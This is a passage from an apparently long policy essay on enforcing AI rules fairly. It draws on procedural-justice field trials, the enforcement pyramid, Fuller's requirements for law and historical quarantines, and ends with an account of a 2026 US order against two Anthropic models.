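The longer script improved drivers' opinions slightly. Satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the ordinary group, and reported compliance was 0.07 higher. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. If the answers followed a bell curve, a driver who heard the script would report more compliance than one who did not about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the script had no effect.

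Even this result needs caution. CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*, an entry in a US Justice Department database of programme evaluations, records that drivers returned only 13.2 per cent of 21,000 questionnaires. The trial measured "compliance" by asking drivers whether they had done what the officer told them during the stop. More drivers in the script group said the stop had changed their views on drink-driving (18 per cent against 15), but the wording of the question left the direction of the change unclear.

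MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried and failed to reproduce the Queensland result in Scotland. They matched the country's 20 road-policing units in pairs and randomly chose one unit from each pair to work through a checklist of messages and hand out a leaflet. Drivers returned 816 questionnaires, a response rate of 6.6 per cent. Ratings of fairness and satisfaction fell in the units with the checklist relative to the other units, although the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Views of police legitimacy did not measurably change.

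One likely reason is that Scottish officers were already explaining their stops and reassuring drivers. At least 80 per cent of respondents gave favourable answers to each question about the encounter, so there was little room for improvement. The checklist may also have made the stops longer or made the officers sound stilted. A regulator that adds a formulaic hearing to a process firms already consider fair could get the same result.

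A later trial in Queensland measured drivers' conduct. In 2017 police sent about 16,000 speeding fines, and roughly half of the drivers, chosen at random, also received a letter explaining how the authorities set speed limits and spend the money from fines. Among drivers aged 25 or over, those who received the letter were 11 per cent less likely to get another speeding fine in the following year. The letter had no clear effect on younger drivers. Nobody measured whether the recipients thought the police were fairer, so the safety information in the letter may explain the result.

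The most intensive trial took place in the American cities of Tucson, Cambridge and Houston. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, gave half of 28 officers a 40-hour course in procedural justice and randomly assigned those officers to half of 120 crime hot spots, each a single residential street with a great deal of crime. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on patrol and found the trained officers more respectful, more neutral and more willing to listen.

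Over nine months, the trained officers made more than 60 per cent fewer arrests than the others, and recorded crime on their streets was 14 per cent lower relative to the comparison streets. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force. But their views of police legitimacy, and even of procedural justice, did not differ measurably from those of residents on the comparison streets.

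That fits poorly with Tyler's theory that fairer treatment reduces crime by making people see the police as more legitimate, because crime seems to have fallen without that change in people's views. The fall in crime is uncertain, though, since calls from the public about crime did not decline significantly. Trained officers supplied only about half to three-fifths of police time on their streets, so Weisburd and colleagues suggest that the conduct of untrained officers may have hidden an effect on legitimacy.

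### Correlation and cause

Surveys repeatedly find that people who think the police are fair also say they obey the law. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) argue that researchers have mistaken this correlation for causation. They found no convincing evidence that a policy of fairer treatment changes people's views of legitimacy and thereby increases compliance. Telep also worked on the hot-spots trial, which later failed to find the same link.

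The correlation has other possible explanations. Trinkner and colleagues (2019) note in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* that the influence might run the other way, because someone who already accepts police authority may judge the same conduct more kindly. Or both attitudes may come from upbringing. Nagin and Telep think that family, community and history shape people's views of authority over a lifetime, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change them much. Nagin and Telep still favour fair treatment because they consider it valuable whether or not it reduces crime.

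Tyler replied to an earlier version of this criticism in 2017, arguing that experiments in other fields, together with other causal studies, are enough to justify going ahead with reform (summarised in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness*, 2017). Those experiments make the theory more plausible, but they cannot show how large the effect is when a police officer or regulator imposes a burden, and the Queensland roadside results suggest that it may be very small.

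Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, argues that the research also neglects what authorities do, as opposed to how politely they do it. For instance, none of the field experiments varied whether the police acted lawfully, so they could not show that manners matter more than lawfulness. Thacher's most useful example for regulators is the federal agents who collected liquor taxes in the late nineteenth century. Neighbours warned illegal distillers when the agents were coming, and few people would testify or serve on juries. The agents eventually won cooperation by limiting their own power. They concentrated on deliberate offenders, offered clemency and seized less property. An AI regulator probably can't make up for excessive demands with courteous hearings.

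### Conditional cooperation

Some people will obey a burdensome rule as long as they see others obeying it, a disposition called conditional cooperation. In the 1980s, the political scientist Margaret Levi called tax payment "quasi-voluntary compliance" because taxpayers choose to pay, but the state punishes those it catches not paying. In her account, their willingness to pay depends on confidence that both the government and other taxpayers will keep their sides of the bargain. Levi, Tyler and Sacks, in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, extend the idea to military enlistment and expect more compliance of this kind when people regard the government as legitimate.

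Punishment therefore does two jobs. It frightens people who would otherwise cheat, and it assures the willing that cheats won't take advantage of them.

The second job matters a great deal when firms compete. Suppose a rule requires a month of testing before a developer releases a model. The delay costs the developer $4 million in postponed sales if every rival waits too, but $40 million if the rivals ignore the rule and take its customers. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine must exceed $8 million to make compliance pay in the first case and $80 million in the second. Enforcement against one firm therefore makes compliance cheaper for the others.

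Economists use public goods games to study the problem, and F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011) describes one played by 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives. Players receive tokens and may keep them or contribute them to a common pot, which the experimenter usually doubles and shares equally among everyone. In a group of ten, a player gets back only a fifth of each token they contribute. Everyone would double their money if all contributed everything, but each player does better by keeping their tokens while the others contribute.

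Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, added a monitor who could punish players. Some groups elected their monitor, and others had one chosen at random. Players responded more to the authority of an elected monitor, which suggests that how a person gains the power to punish affects how well punishment works. They also studied the farmers' real organisations, where, according to The Living Library, members cooperated more if they considered their leaders legitimate. This second finding is a correlation, and it could arise because successful groups come to admire their leaders.

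Letting people vote on the rules does not always help. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted laboratory participants into cooperative and uncooperative groups by how they had played an earlier game. The uncooperative groups contributed generously under fixed rules with high penalties, but not when they could vote on the rules. Letting reluctant firms design their own penalties could fail in the same way.

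*Punishment*, a review of research on sanctions, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they gained from the punishments they imposed. This is a reason to pay fines for breaking AI rules into general public funds instead of the budget of the agency that imposes them.

### The enforcement pyramid

Some firms are willing to comply and others are not, and regulators often can't tell which are which at the start. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion, move to a harsher measure each time a firm refuses to cooperate, and return to milder ones when it puts things right. They drew the measures as a pyramid because regulators should use the mildest ones, at the bottom, most often. The table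 applies their example pyramid, from bottom to top, to a developer that keeps filing incident reports late.

| Step | Measure | What it could mean for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion | Officials explain the deadline and help fix the reporting system |
| 2 | Warning letter | A formal notice sets a date and states the next penalty |
| 3 | Civil penalty | A fine |
| 4 | Criminal penalty | Prosecution of the company or the executives responsible |
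| 5 | Suspension of licence | An order to take the model offline until reporting works |
| 6 | Loss of licence | A permanent ban on offering the model |

Starting with the mildest enforcement measures takes few resources and avoids antagonising firms that meant to comply. Penalties can weaken a firm's existing willingness to comply, an effect known as crowding out. A developer that promptly reports its own failure would normally face only mild measures, and a safe harbour would make this practice a rule by promising reduced penalties for prompt and honest reports.

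Persuasion works on unwilling firms only if they expect something worse to follow. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year, the first fine is $1 million, the second is $5 million, and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. A firm that looks only one year ahead will break the rule at first, because the expected penalty is $0.5 million. Once it has paid the first fine, the expected penalty rises to $2.5 million and compliance becomes cheaper.

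The example also shows a weakness, because the regulator tolerates a first violation. That may be acceptable for a late report, but not for the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, where the regulator would have to start near the top of its range of penalties.

The intermediate steps matter because a regulator that can only impose a ban will hesitate to do so for a minor offence, and firms know this. California's present law has a gap of this kind because it provides for nothing harsher than fines. The proposed shutdown power would not fill the gap, because a developer that only filed every report late would never face it. The EU's measures are more complete, ranging from fines to withdrawal.

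Escalation also requires officials to judge how cooperative each firm is. Two developers could receive different penalties for the same violation because one had a worse record, and without published reasons the difference would look like favouritism. Years of close dealing between regulators and firms can also lead to regulatory capture. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the regulator's information and a place in the negotiations, although AI developers would probably object to sharing security details so widely.

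### How penalties reassure firms that already comply

News of a penalty can affect firms that were never likely to break the rule. Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American firms in several industries for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005). They asked whether each firm had heard of a particular severe penalty against another company in its industry, and how it had responded to such news.

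Only 42 per cent of respondents could identify that case, but 89 per cent could name some enforcement action against another firm. Sixty-three per cent said they had taken steps to improve compliance after learning of such cases. Most of the firms were already complying for other reasons. Thornton and colleagues concluded that hearing about these cases mainly reassured them that compliance was not foolish and reminded them to check that their routines worked.

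This is conditional cooperation among businesses. A firm that spends money on pollution controls wants to know that its competitors can't skip them without consequences. The figures are self-reported, and firms have a reason to sound law-abiding. Even so, the finding counts against settling violations in secret, because a confidential fine punishes the offender without showing other firms that the rules are enforced.

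### What carries over to AI developers

The deterrence calculation probably describes AI companies better than drivers. A company has lawyers and accountants who can estimate a penalty, so the size of a fine may matter more than studies of individuals suggest. Regulators can also make detection much more likely when they have few firms to watch. Police cannot follow every motorist, but a regulator with 60 inspectors could put ten in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord.

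Tyler's psychological account applies less well to companies, which cannot feel respected or insulted, although their managers can. A memo from University of Chicago Urban Labs defends the theory partly because studies of many kinds of authority have reached similar conclusions. But the roadside and hot-spot trials measured the reactions of drivers and residents. A developer facing the withdrawal of its main product has far more at stake and will care mostly about the outcome. A hearing is still worth holding because the developer may know facts that would change the decision, and its rivals and customers will be watching how officials treat it.

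The Ugandan result applies to voters more than to firms. Citizens may accept penalties more readily from officials who answer to an elected government. Developers that chose their own regulator would be more like Eriksson and Strimling's uncooperative groups, which voted on their own rules.

Conditional cooperation should carry over best to AI developers, because the few rival firms have strong reason to watch one another. They can see when a competitor releases a model, but they usually can't see whether it finished its tests or kept quiet about an incident. Independent audits and published penalties would give them some of that information. Cooperation is also fragile among so few firms. A tax system survives many thousands of evaders, but one leading developer that openly ignored a testing rule could persuade the other five that following it would put them at too great a disadvantage.

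## What even-handed enforcement requires, tested on quarantine and isolation

A penalty against one developer reassures its rivals only if they believe that the same conduct would have brought any of them the same penalty. If officials seem to have chosen the offender because it was unpopular or easy to reach, the rivals may conclude that good relations with officials protect them better than obeying the rule. Public health officers faced this problem long before AI regulators did. Quarantine is a useful test because, like an order to withdraw a model, it can place a heavy burden on someone who has broken no rule.

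### Fuller's requirements for law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked what rules must be like for people to be able to follow them. He imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law for his subjects and fails in eight ways. Each failure corresponds to a requirement, and the table applies these requirements to AI rules.

| Requirement | How an AI rule could fail it |
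|---|---|
| Generality | Officials decide each case separately, without any rule |
| Publicity | Developers learn the reporting criteria only from private letters |
| Prospectivity | A regulator fines a developer for a release that was lawful at the time |
| Clarity | "Serious incident" has no settled meaning |
| Consistency | One duty requires a developer to publish what another requires it to keep secret |
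| Possibility | An order requires a developer to recall copies that strangers have downloaded |
| Constancy | The threshold changes every few weeks |
| Match between declared rule and official action | The law covers every large developer, but officials pursue only one |

Four of these matter most for even-handed enforcement. Generality gives people a class of cases to compare, and publicity lets outsiders make the comparison. Prospectivity stops officials from designing a rule around conduct they already dislike. The fourth is that officials' actions match the rule, and most complaints of favouritism are about this. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applied the generality requirement to the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, arguing that the same reasoning should have led officials to restrict other companies' models too.

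Fuller's requirements mostly concern the form of a law, so an unjust rule can satisfy them. A government could publish a rule confining everyone of one race, announce it in advance and enforce it exactly as written. Even-handed enforcement therefore also requires the rule to sort people or firms by something connected with its purpose. For a quarantine, that means exposure to the disease.

### Differences in treatment that can be fair

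Treating cases alike sometimes requires different measures. A flat fine burdens a large developer far less than a small one, so if the fine is meant to deter, a percentage of revenue treats the two more equally.

Enforcement can vary with risk and still be even-handed. A regulator may require more tests of a model that can help design a virus than of one that only writes advertisements. But it has to measure risk the same way for every developer and relax the requirement if new evidence shows the risk is lower.

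A regulator with too few inspectors has to set priorities. Suppose it oversees ten developers and can inspect three a year. It might inspect the two that had serious incidents last year and choose the third by lot from the other eight, each of which would have a 12.5 per cent chance. The developers' chances differ, but all ten face the same procedure. The regulator can publish the procedure and still surprise the developer chosen by lot if it keeps the result of the draw secret.

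Selective enforcement means choosing among comparable violators for a reason unrelated to the rule's purpose, such as a firm's criticism of a minister. A single case rarely proves it. If five developers file equally late reports and the regulator fines only the minister's critic, picking one at random would have produced that result one time in five. If the same thing happened in three separate years, the chance would be one in 125. This calculation assumes that the five cases were alike, which the regulator usually disputes.

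### Five questions for any enforcement action

These distinctions lead to five questions:

1. What is the rule, and did officials announce it before they applied it?
2. Who are the comparable cases?
3. Did officials treat them alike?
4. What reason did officials give for any difference, and does the evidence support it?
5. Who could review the decision, and could they do so soon enough to matter?

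The second question is often the hardest, because any two cases differ in some way. Officials know much more than outsiders about the cases they chose not to pursue, so it is reasonable to expect them to explain their choice. The questions apply to audits and to fines for refusing vaccination, as well as to the quarantines below.

### Plague in San Francisco, 1900

In May 1900 San Francisco's board of health declared that the city had bubonic plague. Health officers then stopped Chinese residents from leaving unless they accepted an injection called Haffkine Prophylactic. The US surgeon general had also instructed the port's quarantine officer by telegram to make transport companies refuse "Asiatics" who lacked the officer's certificate. A Chinese resident, Wong Wai, sued on behalf of the 25,000 Chinese people in the city.

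The comparable cases were the other 325,000 or so inhabitants, who could come and go freely. In *Wong Wai v. Williamson* (1900), the federal judge William Morrow noted that officials had not declared any house or block infected, so they had no finding that Chinese residents were more exposed than their neighbours. The board's lawyer suggested that Chinese people were more susceptible to plague but offered no evidence.

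The injection did not even suit its purpose. According to the surgeon general's own instructions, it protected people before exposure and could kill someone already infected. Officials were giving it to travellers leaving an infected city, though it might have made sense for those entering one. Morrow ordered the officials to stop. He also observed that the city's legislature, the board of supervisors, had passed no rule on the subject.

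After reporting nine plague deaths, the board next quarantined a twelve-block district whose boundaries, described by street name, looked neutral. Jew Ho, a grocer inside the district, sued because his customers could no longer reach him. Morrow (1900), in *Jew Ho v. Williamson et al*, found that the line actually ran behind certain houses. On one block of Stockton Street, it excluded two properties belonging to people of another race but included Chinese residents who were similarly placed. Officials said the Chinese residents might infect one another, but that did not explain why their excluded neighbours would be safe.

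Morrow relied on *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, an 1886 US Supreme Court decision on San Francisco's enforcement of a laundry ordinance. The court held that a law can be fair on its face and still deny people equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". The injection policy had been unfair by design, whereas the quarantine was neutral as written and became unequal when officials marked out its boundary.

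The quarantine was also badly designed. It confined about 10,000 people who could mix freely, including residents of two or three blocks where nobody had found a suspected case. Morrow thought confining them together would spread any plague that was there. He let the board quarantine particular places where it suspected plague, and ruled that a doctor chosen by a Chinese association could attend autopsies, so the community could check the evidence as well as sue.

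Morrow personally doubted that the city had plague, though he left the question to the board. Two years later, *Annotations* (1902), a column in the British journal *The Hospital*, reported that plague had been present all along. The danger was real, but the enforcement was still unfair. A regulator could likewise single out an AI developer unfairly even if the developer's model is dangerous, so evidence about the model's safety and evidence about fair treatment have to be judged separately.

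The lawsuits are the best evidence that unequal treatment caused resistance, because the plaintiffs themselves complained of it. The evidence from outside the courts is harder to interpret. An earlier column, *Annotations* (1900), reported that a Chinese organisation had threatened to kill anyone who accepted the injection, but people also had medical reasons to fear it. The 1902 column counted more than 30 cases in seven months and the same number of deaths. Since many people survive plague, its writer inferred that families were reporting only the hopeless cases. The families may have distrusted officials after 1900, but any quarantine gives people a reason to hide illness. The writer also accused state and city officials of suppressing the news.

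### Smallpox in Milwaukee, 1894

Milwaukee's health commissioner, Walter Kempster, could not compel anyone to be vaccinated in the smallpox outbreak of 1894. He could only quarantine patients at home or send the sickest to the city's Isolation Hospital. *When Efforts To Halt Smallpox In Milwaukee Provoked Fear And Fury* (Soth, 2020) recounts that Kempster became more aggressive as cases rose, at least on the South Side, where many Polish immigrants lived. Officials took some patients, including children, from their homes by force, and gave richer areas more leeway.

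Leniency by neighbourhood used wealth as a rough substitute for the risk of infection. Housing could have been a fair reason to treat patients differently, since a patient in a large house might have a separate room, while one in a small cottage might infect the whole family. But a rule based on rooms would have let some Polish families keep their sick at home and sent some patients from richer districts to hospital.

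Crowds gathered to stop the removals, and newspapers described women armed with potato mashers and butcher knives. About forty men set out to burn down the hospital, but a minister turned them back. The city council impeached Commissioner Kempster as the epidemic peaked in October, and later removed him from office by 22 votes to 14. Smallpox killed 244 people before the outbreak ended in 1895. Through the impeachment, the council reviewed Kempster's conduct, but this came months after the first removals and gave patients no way to challenge their own removal.

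The medical historian Judith Walzer Leavitt attributes much of the trouble to enforcement that people saw as completely unfair. She contrasts it with New York's response in 1947, when officials worked through churches, synagogues and parents' groups and advertised vaccination in several languages. Fairness may explain some of the difference, but the two outbreaks were half a century apart and differed in many other ways.

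Some South Side families in Milwaukee were hiding cases before Kempster's tactics hardened, because they feared the hospital and resented orders to stay at home. The Milwaukee Anti-Vaccination Society dated from 1891 and had both German and Polish members. Kempster had also angered politicians by refusing to hire the people they recommended. Unequal force did not create the distrust, but it probably made the resistance worse and helps to explain why the resistance centred on the South Side.

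### Mary Mallon and the other typhoid carriers

Mary Mallon was an Irish-born cook in New York who carried typhoid bacteria without appearing ill. *Typhoid Mary* (Soper, 1919), written by the engineer who traced her, linked her to 26 cases and one death by 1907. She refused to give samples, so the health department seized and confined her on an island in the East River. A new health commissioner, Ernst Lederle, released her in 1910 on condition that she stop cooking. In 1915 investigators found her working under a false name in the kitchen of a maternity hospital, where typhoid had infected 25 people and killed two. The city confined her again until her death in 1938.

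In 1907 Mary Mallon was the first healthy typhoid carrier New York City had identified, so officials had no other known carrier to compare her with. They could still estimate how many others there were. *The tragedy of Typhoid Mary* (Prabhu, 2021) quotes W. P. Mason of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who estimated in 1909 that New York State had about 560 carriers and asked why the authorities should imprison only one.

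Mallon's treatment looked less even-handed as the city found other carriers. Long's *Mary Mallon and Typhoid Fever* reports that Alphonse Cotils, a bakery owner, broke an agreement not to handle food, and that in 1924 a judge found him guilty but would not jail him because of his health. Another New York carrier, Tony Labella, infected more than twice as many people as the 47 Mallon is known to have infected, according to O'Toole's *Typhoid Mary's infamy recalled with each new epidemic*. PBS's *Typhoid Mary* adds that many carriers who disobeyed the health department remained free while Mallon was on the island, and that officials chose to make an "object lesson" of her.

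Officials did have a reason to confine her in 1915, because she had broken the condition of her release and hospital patients had died. That distinguishes her from carriers who obeyed, but Cotils had broken his agreement too. The danger to a maternity ward might justify treating her more severely than a baker, but it is much harder to see how it justified confining her for 23 years while leaving him free. Leavitt argues that prejudice against Irish immigrants, women and domestic servants contributed to the difference.

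Court review came late and covered too little. Mallon had no hearing before the city confined her, and a court did not consider her case until 1909. By then the city's laboratory had found typhoid bacteria in 120 of her 163 samples. The judges relied on those results and sent her back to the island. Long explains that the judges considered whether the department could detain her, but not whether it had respected her rights when it seized her.

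Mallon resisted by changing her name and returning to cooking, but there is little evidence that she did so because other carriers were free. She never accepted that she was a carrier, and the laundry job that Lederle helped her find paid less than cooking. PBS suggests that retraining and a secure income might have won her cooperation.

Charles Chapin, who ran public health in Providence, Rhode Island, proposed a better rule in 1910, which was to bar known carriers from jobs such as cooking. This was milder than isolation, and a city could apply it to every carrier it found and still prevent much of the harm. Long quotes Chapin as arguing that isolating the few carriers officials could find was "practically useless, and therefore unjust". That goes slightly too far, since confining one cook would prevent the infections she would otherwise have caused.

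### The quarantine of West Point, 2014

On 16 August 2014, residents of West Point, a crowded neighbourhood in Liberia's capital, Monrovia, raided a holding centre for suspected Ebola patients. Seventeen patients fled or were dragged out. Four days later, the government sealed off the neighbourhood with tens of thousands of people inside. On the first morning of the quarantine, security forces helped the neighbourhood's commissioner, Miatta Flowers, move her family out, as The New York Times reported in *Liberia's Military Tries to Remedy Tension Over Ebola Quarantine*.

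Accounts differ on how far her departure caused the riot that followed. NPR reporter Nurith Aizenman, who was there, said the violence began when police escorted an official's family out, according to GBH's *Liberia Blocks Off Neighborhood In Ebola Quarantine, Sparking Riot* (2014). Time also describes onlookers' fury at the attempted departure. The New York Times instead emphasises residents' anger at being cut off from the city, and BuzzFeed News' *Liberia Quarantines Township Where Residents Attacked Ebola Clinic* describes soldiers evacuating Flowers as anger spread. Most likely, the exemption set off a crowd that was already angry. Even so, Aizenman's account is the most direct evidence in these four cases that a visible exemption led to resistance.

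Security forces opened fire, wounding two young men and killing a fifteen-year-old boy, Shakie Kamara. Some people bribed soldiers to let them leave, and the government ended the quarantine after ten days, according to *Ebola, quarantine, and the need for a new ethical framework*.

Flowers might have been exposed to Ebola like anyone else in West Point, so a threat from the crowd could be a good reason to move her but not to release her from quarantine. Officials could have announced that the family would spend the usual 21 days under observation somewhere else. That would have protected her while still guarding against the spread of infection.

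Later interviews suggest that unfairness was only one of several grievances. For *Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia* (2015), Pellecchia, Crestani and colleagues held group discussions with 432 people and interviewed 30 individually. Two students from West Point complained that nobody had explained the disease and that the government had sent police instead of clinics. People elsewhere said food reached quarantined households only intermittently. Inequality came up more directly in accounts of how the dead were treated, because families who could afford bribes could bury their relatives while poorer families had to accept cremation.

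People accepted milder measures more readily. In one part of Monrovia, a local leader asked 52 people who had been in contact with Ebola patients to be available for daily checks, but let them go out for food and work. Pellecchia and colleagues interviewed volunteers, so we can't tell from their interviews how common each view was. *Community Quarantine to Interrupt Ebola Virus Transmission* (Nyenswah, Blackley and colleagues, 2015) describes how officials in Mawah, a village of about 800 people, explained Ebola to local leaders and sought their cooperation before quarantining the community. In West Point, a city district and so harder to consult than a village, residents woke up to find barricades already in place.

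A representative survey offers broader evidence on a different question. Blair, Morse and Tsai's *Public health and public trust* found that Monrovia residents with little trust in the government were much less likely to take precautions against Ebola at home. Unequal enforcement could reduce that trust, but so could poor services or memories of civil war. The finding is also a correlation, so it can't establish that distrust caused people to take fewer precautions.

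### Thresholds, open weights and foreign developers

Judging whether two parties are comparable is harder under AI rules than in most of these cases. A revenue threshold, for example, treats two very similar firms differently. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue of $510 million has the full set of duties, and one with $490 million does not. Unlike the quarantine line that ran behind the houses on Stockton Street, the threshold applies to everyone, and the legislature announced it in advance.

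Revenue is still a poor measure of danger. A well-funded start-up could train a highly capable model before earning much, and its low revenue would not make the model safer. Computing power is a more direct measure, although better training methods may produce equally dangerous models with less of it. A legislature could tie safety duties to a model's capabilities and use revenue only to set fees and fines. It should also explain how it chose the threshold, because one that covers a disliked firm but narrowly excludes its nearest rival singles out that firm, even if the rule is worded generally.

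Open-weight models raise a different problem. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download and run a copy. Suppose a regulator finds the same dangerous ability in an open-weight model and in one that users can reach only through its developer's servers. The developer of the server-based model can switch it off within hours. The open-weight developer can remove its official download and warn users, but it cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

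Fuller's requirement that laws not demand the impossible rules out punishing the open-weight developer for failing to isolate a model it has already released. The developer with more control over its model therefore loses more, even though its model is no more dangerous. A regulator can reduce this unfairness by reviewing open-weight models more strictly before release, because it cannot have them isolated afterward. The stricter review would be even-handed because the difference in treatment follows from the purpose of preventing harm.

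Before ordering the other model's withdrawal, the regulator should also ask how much danger the order would remove. If anyone can download an open-weight model with the same ability for free, withdrawal may hurt ordinary users and achieve little. Chapin similarly feared that confining a few carriers would achieve little. The order would be easier to justify if the open-weight model were less capable or much harder to use.

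A rule that applies equally to foreign and domestic developers can still be harder to enforce against the foreign ones. The EU AI Act covers providers that offer general-purpose models in the Union wherever they are based, and it generally requires those based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the Union. A regulator may still struggle to inspect an office abroad or collect a fine. Domestic developers bear the cost of this weaker enforcement. In the earlier example of a month's testing, a foreign rival that ignored the rule and took a quarter of the $36 million at stake would raise the developer's cost from $4 million to $13 million.

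A regulator that cannot penalise a foreign firm is in a different position from one that chooses not to. Officials can often act against local cloud companies or distributors that offer the foreign model. If they don't, and they fine a domestic developer for the same violation, they owe that developer an explanation. If they have tried everything the law allows, the domestic developer is still treated unfairly, but not out of favouritism, and an agreement with the other government is a better remedy than exempting domestic firms.

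### The first firm to be penalised

A regulator has to penalise some developer first, so that developer cannot defend itself by pointing out that no other firm has been penalised. Mallon was in a similar position in 1907, and the stronger complaint about her treatment arose later, when the city found comparable carriers and left them free. The fairness of a first penalty therefore depends partly on how the regulator treats later, comparable violations by other firms.

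Some of this can be checked at once, because the regulator can publish an anonymous list of the other suspected violations it knew about and explain why it acted on this one. A good reason would be that the violation was especially clear or dangerous. A firm's fame is a worse reason, even though penalizing a famous firm might deter more violations by attracting more attention. Officials who want to make an example of a firm are somewhat tempted to choose the defendant first and find reasons afterwards.

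A first penalty can also breach prospectivity if it settles what a vague rule means. This could happen under the EU AI Act, where the definition of a "serious incident" is unsettled. If the European Commission first announced a broad reading in a decision to fine one developer, that developer would be punished under a reading it hadn't been told about, while its rivals would learn of it without being fined. The Commission could avoid this by publishing its reading and giving every developer time to adjust before fining anyone under it.

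### The objection that some selectivity is unavoidable

Even-handed enforcement does not require regulators to catch every violator, which none can do. If it did, any offender could escape a penalty by pointing to another who had not been caught. A developer that hid an incident is still at fault if its rivals did the same and went unpunished, and the usual remedy is to pursue the rivals too. Cancelling the penalty makes sense when officials chose the offender for an improper reason, as in *Yick Wo*.

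Courts can't be relied on to uncover improper reasons for enforcement decisions. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that defendants who allege racially selective prosecution must show that prosecutors spared similar people of another race. Prosecutors usually hold the records that would show this. An AI regulator could make the comparison possible by regularly publishing how many suspected violations it examined, what it did about each, and why, removing firms' names where necessary.

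Emergencies are a better argument for selectivity. An official who learns that a model is helping someone make a weapon should not survey the whole industry before acting. Morrow accepted that a great calamity would justify wide discretion, and under his reasoning the board could still have closed an infected house that night. The danger would justify an immediate order against the first model. The regulator could then have, say, two weeks to test comparable models and publish the results, which would help decide whether the order should continue.

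Enforcement can also be equal but too harsh. New York could have treated Mallon equally by confining all of the state's estimated 560 carriers, which would have been far worse than confining one. A regulator therefore has to ask separately whether a measure is necessary, though comparing similar cases helps answer that too. If officials would be unwilling to impose the same order on every developer with a similar model, either this developer's case differs in some way they can explain, or the order is too harsh.

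## The June 2026 order to withdraw two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both down for everyone. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The order lasted eighteen days. Officials issued it privately, with no court involved, against a company that was already suing another government department. It therefore raises most of the same fairness questions as the quarantine cases.

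### The earlier dispute with the defence department

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and observes that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security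 while the other treated it as essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He issued the formal determination on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. Its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the claim that the government could no longer trust the company. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government, and that they were required to give the company a chance to respond before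 acting. Lin accepted that the department could choose its own AI suppliers.

In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by a 2–1 vote. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could make military operations fail. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because under the law before them a company could be a risk without any bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

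For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the department had reached its conclusion first and found reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s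 Case Next?*).

This penalty seems to have alarmed some employees of Anthropic's rivals, although a penalty is supposed to reassure an offender's rivals. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the brief does not show what their employers thought.

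### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

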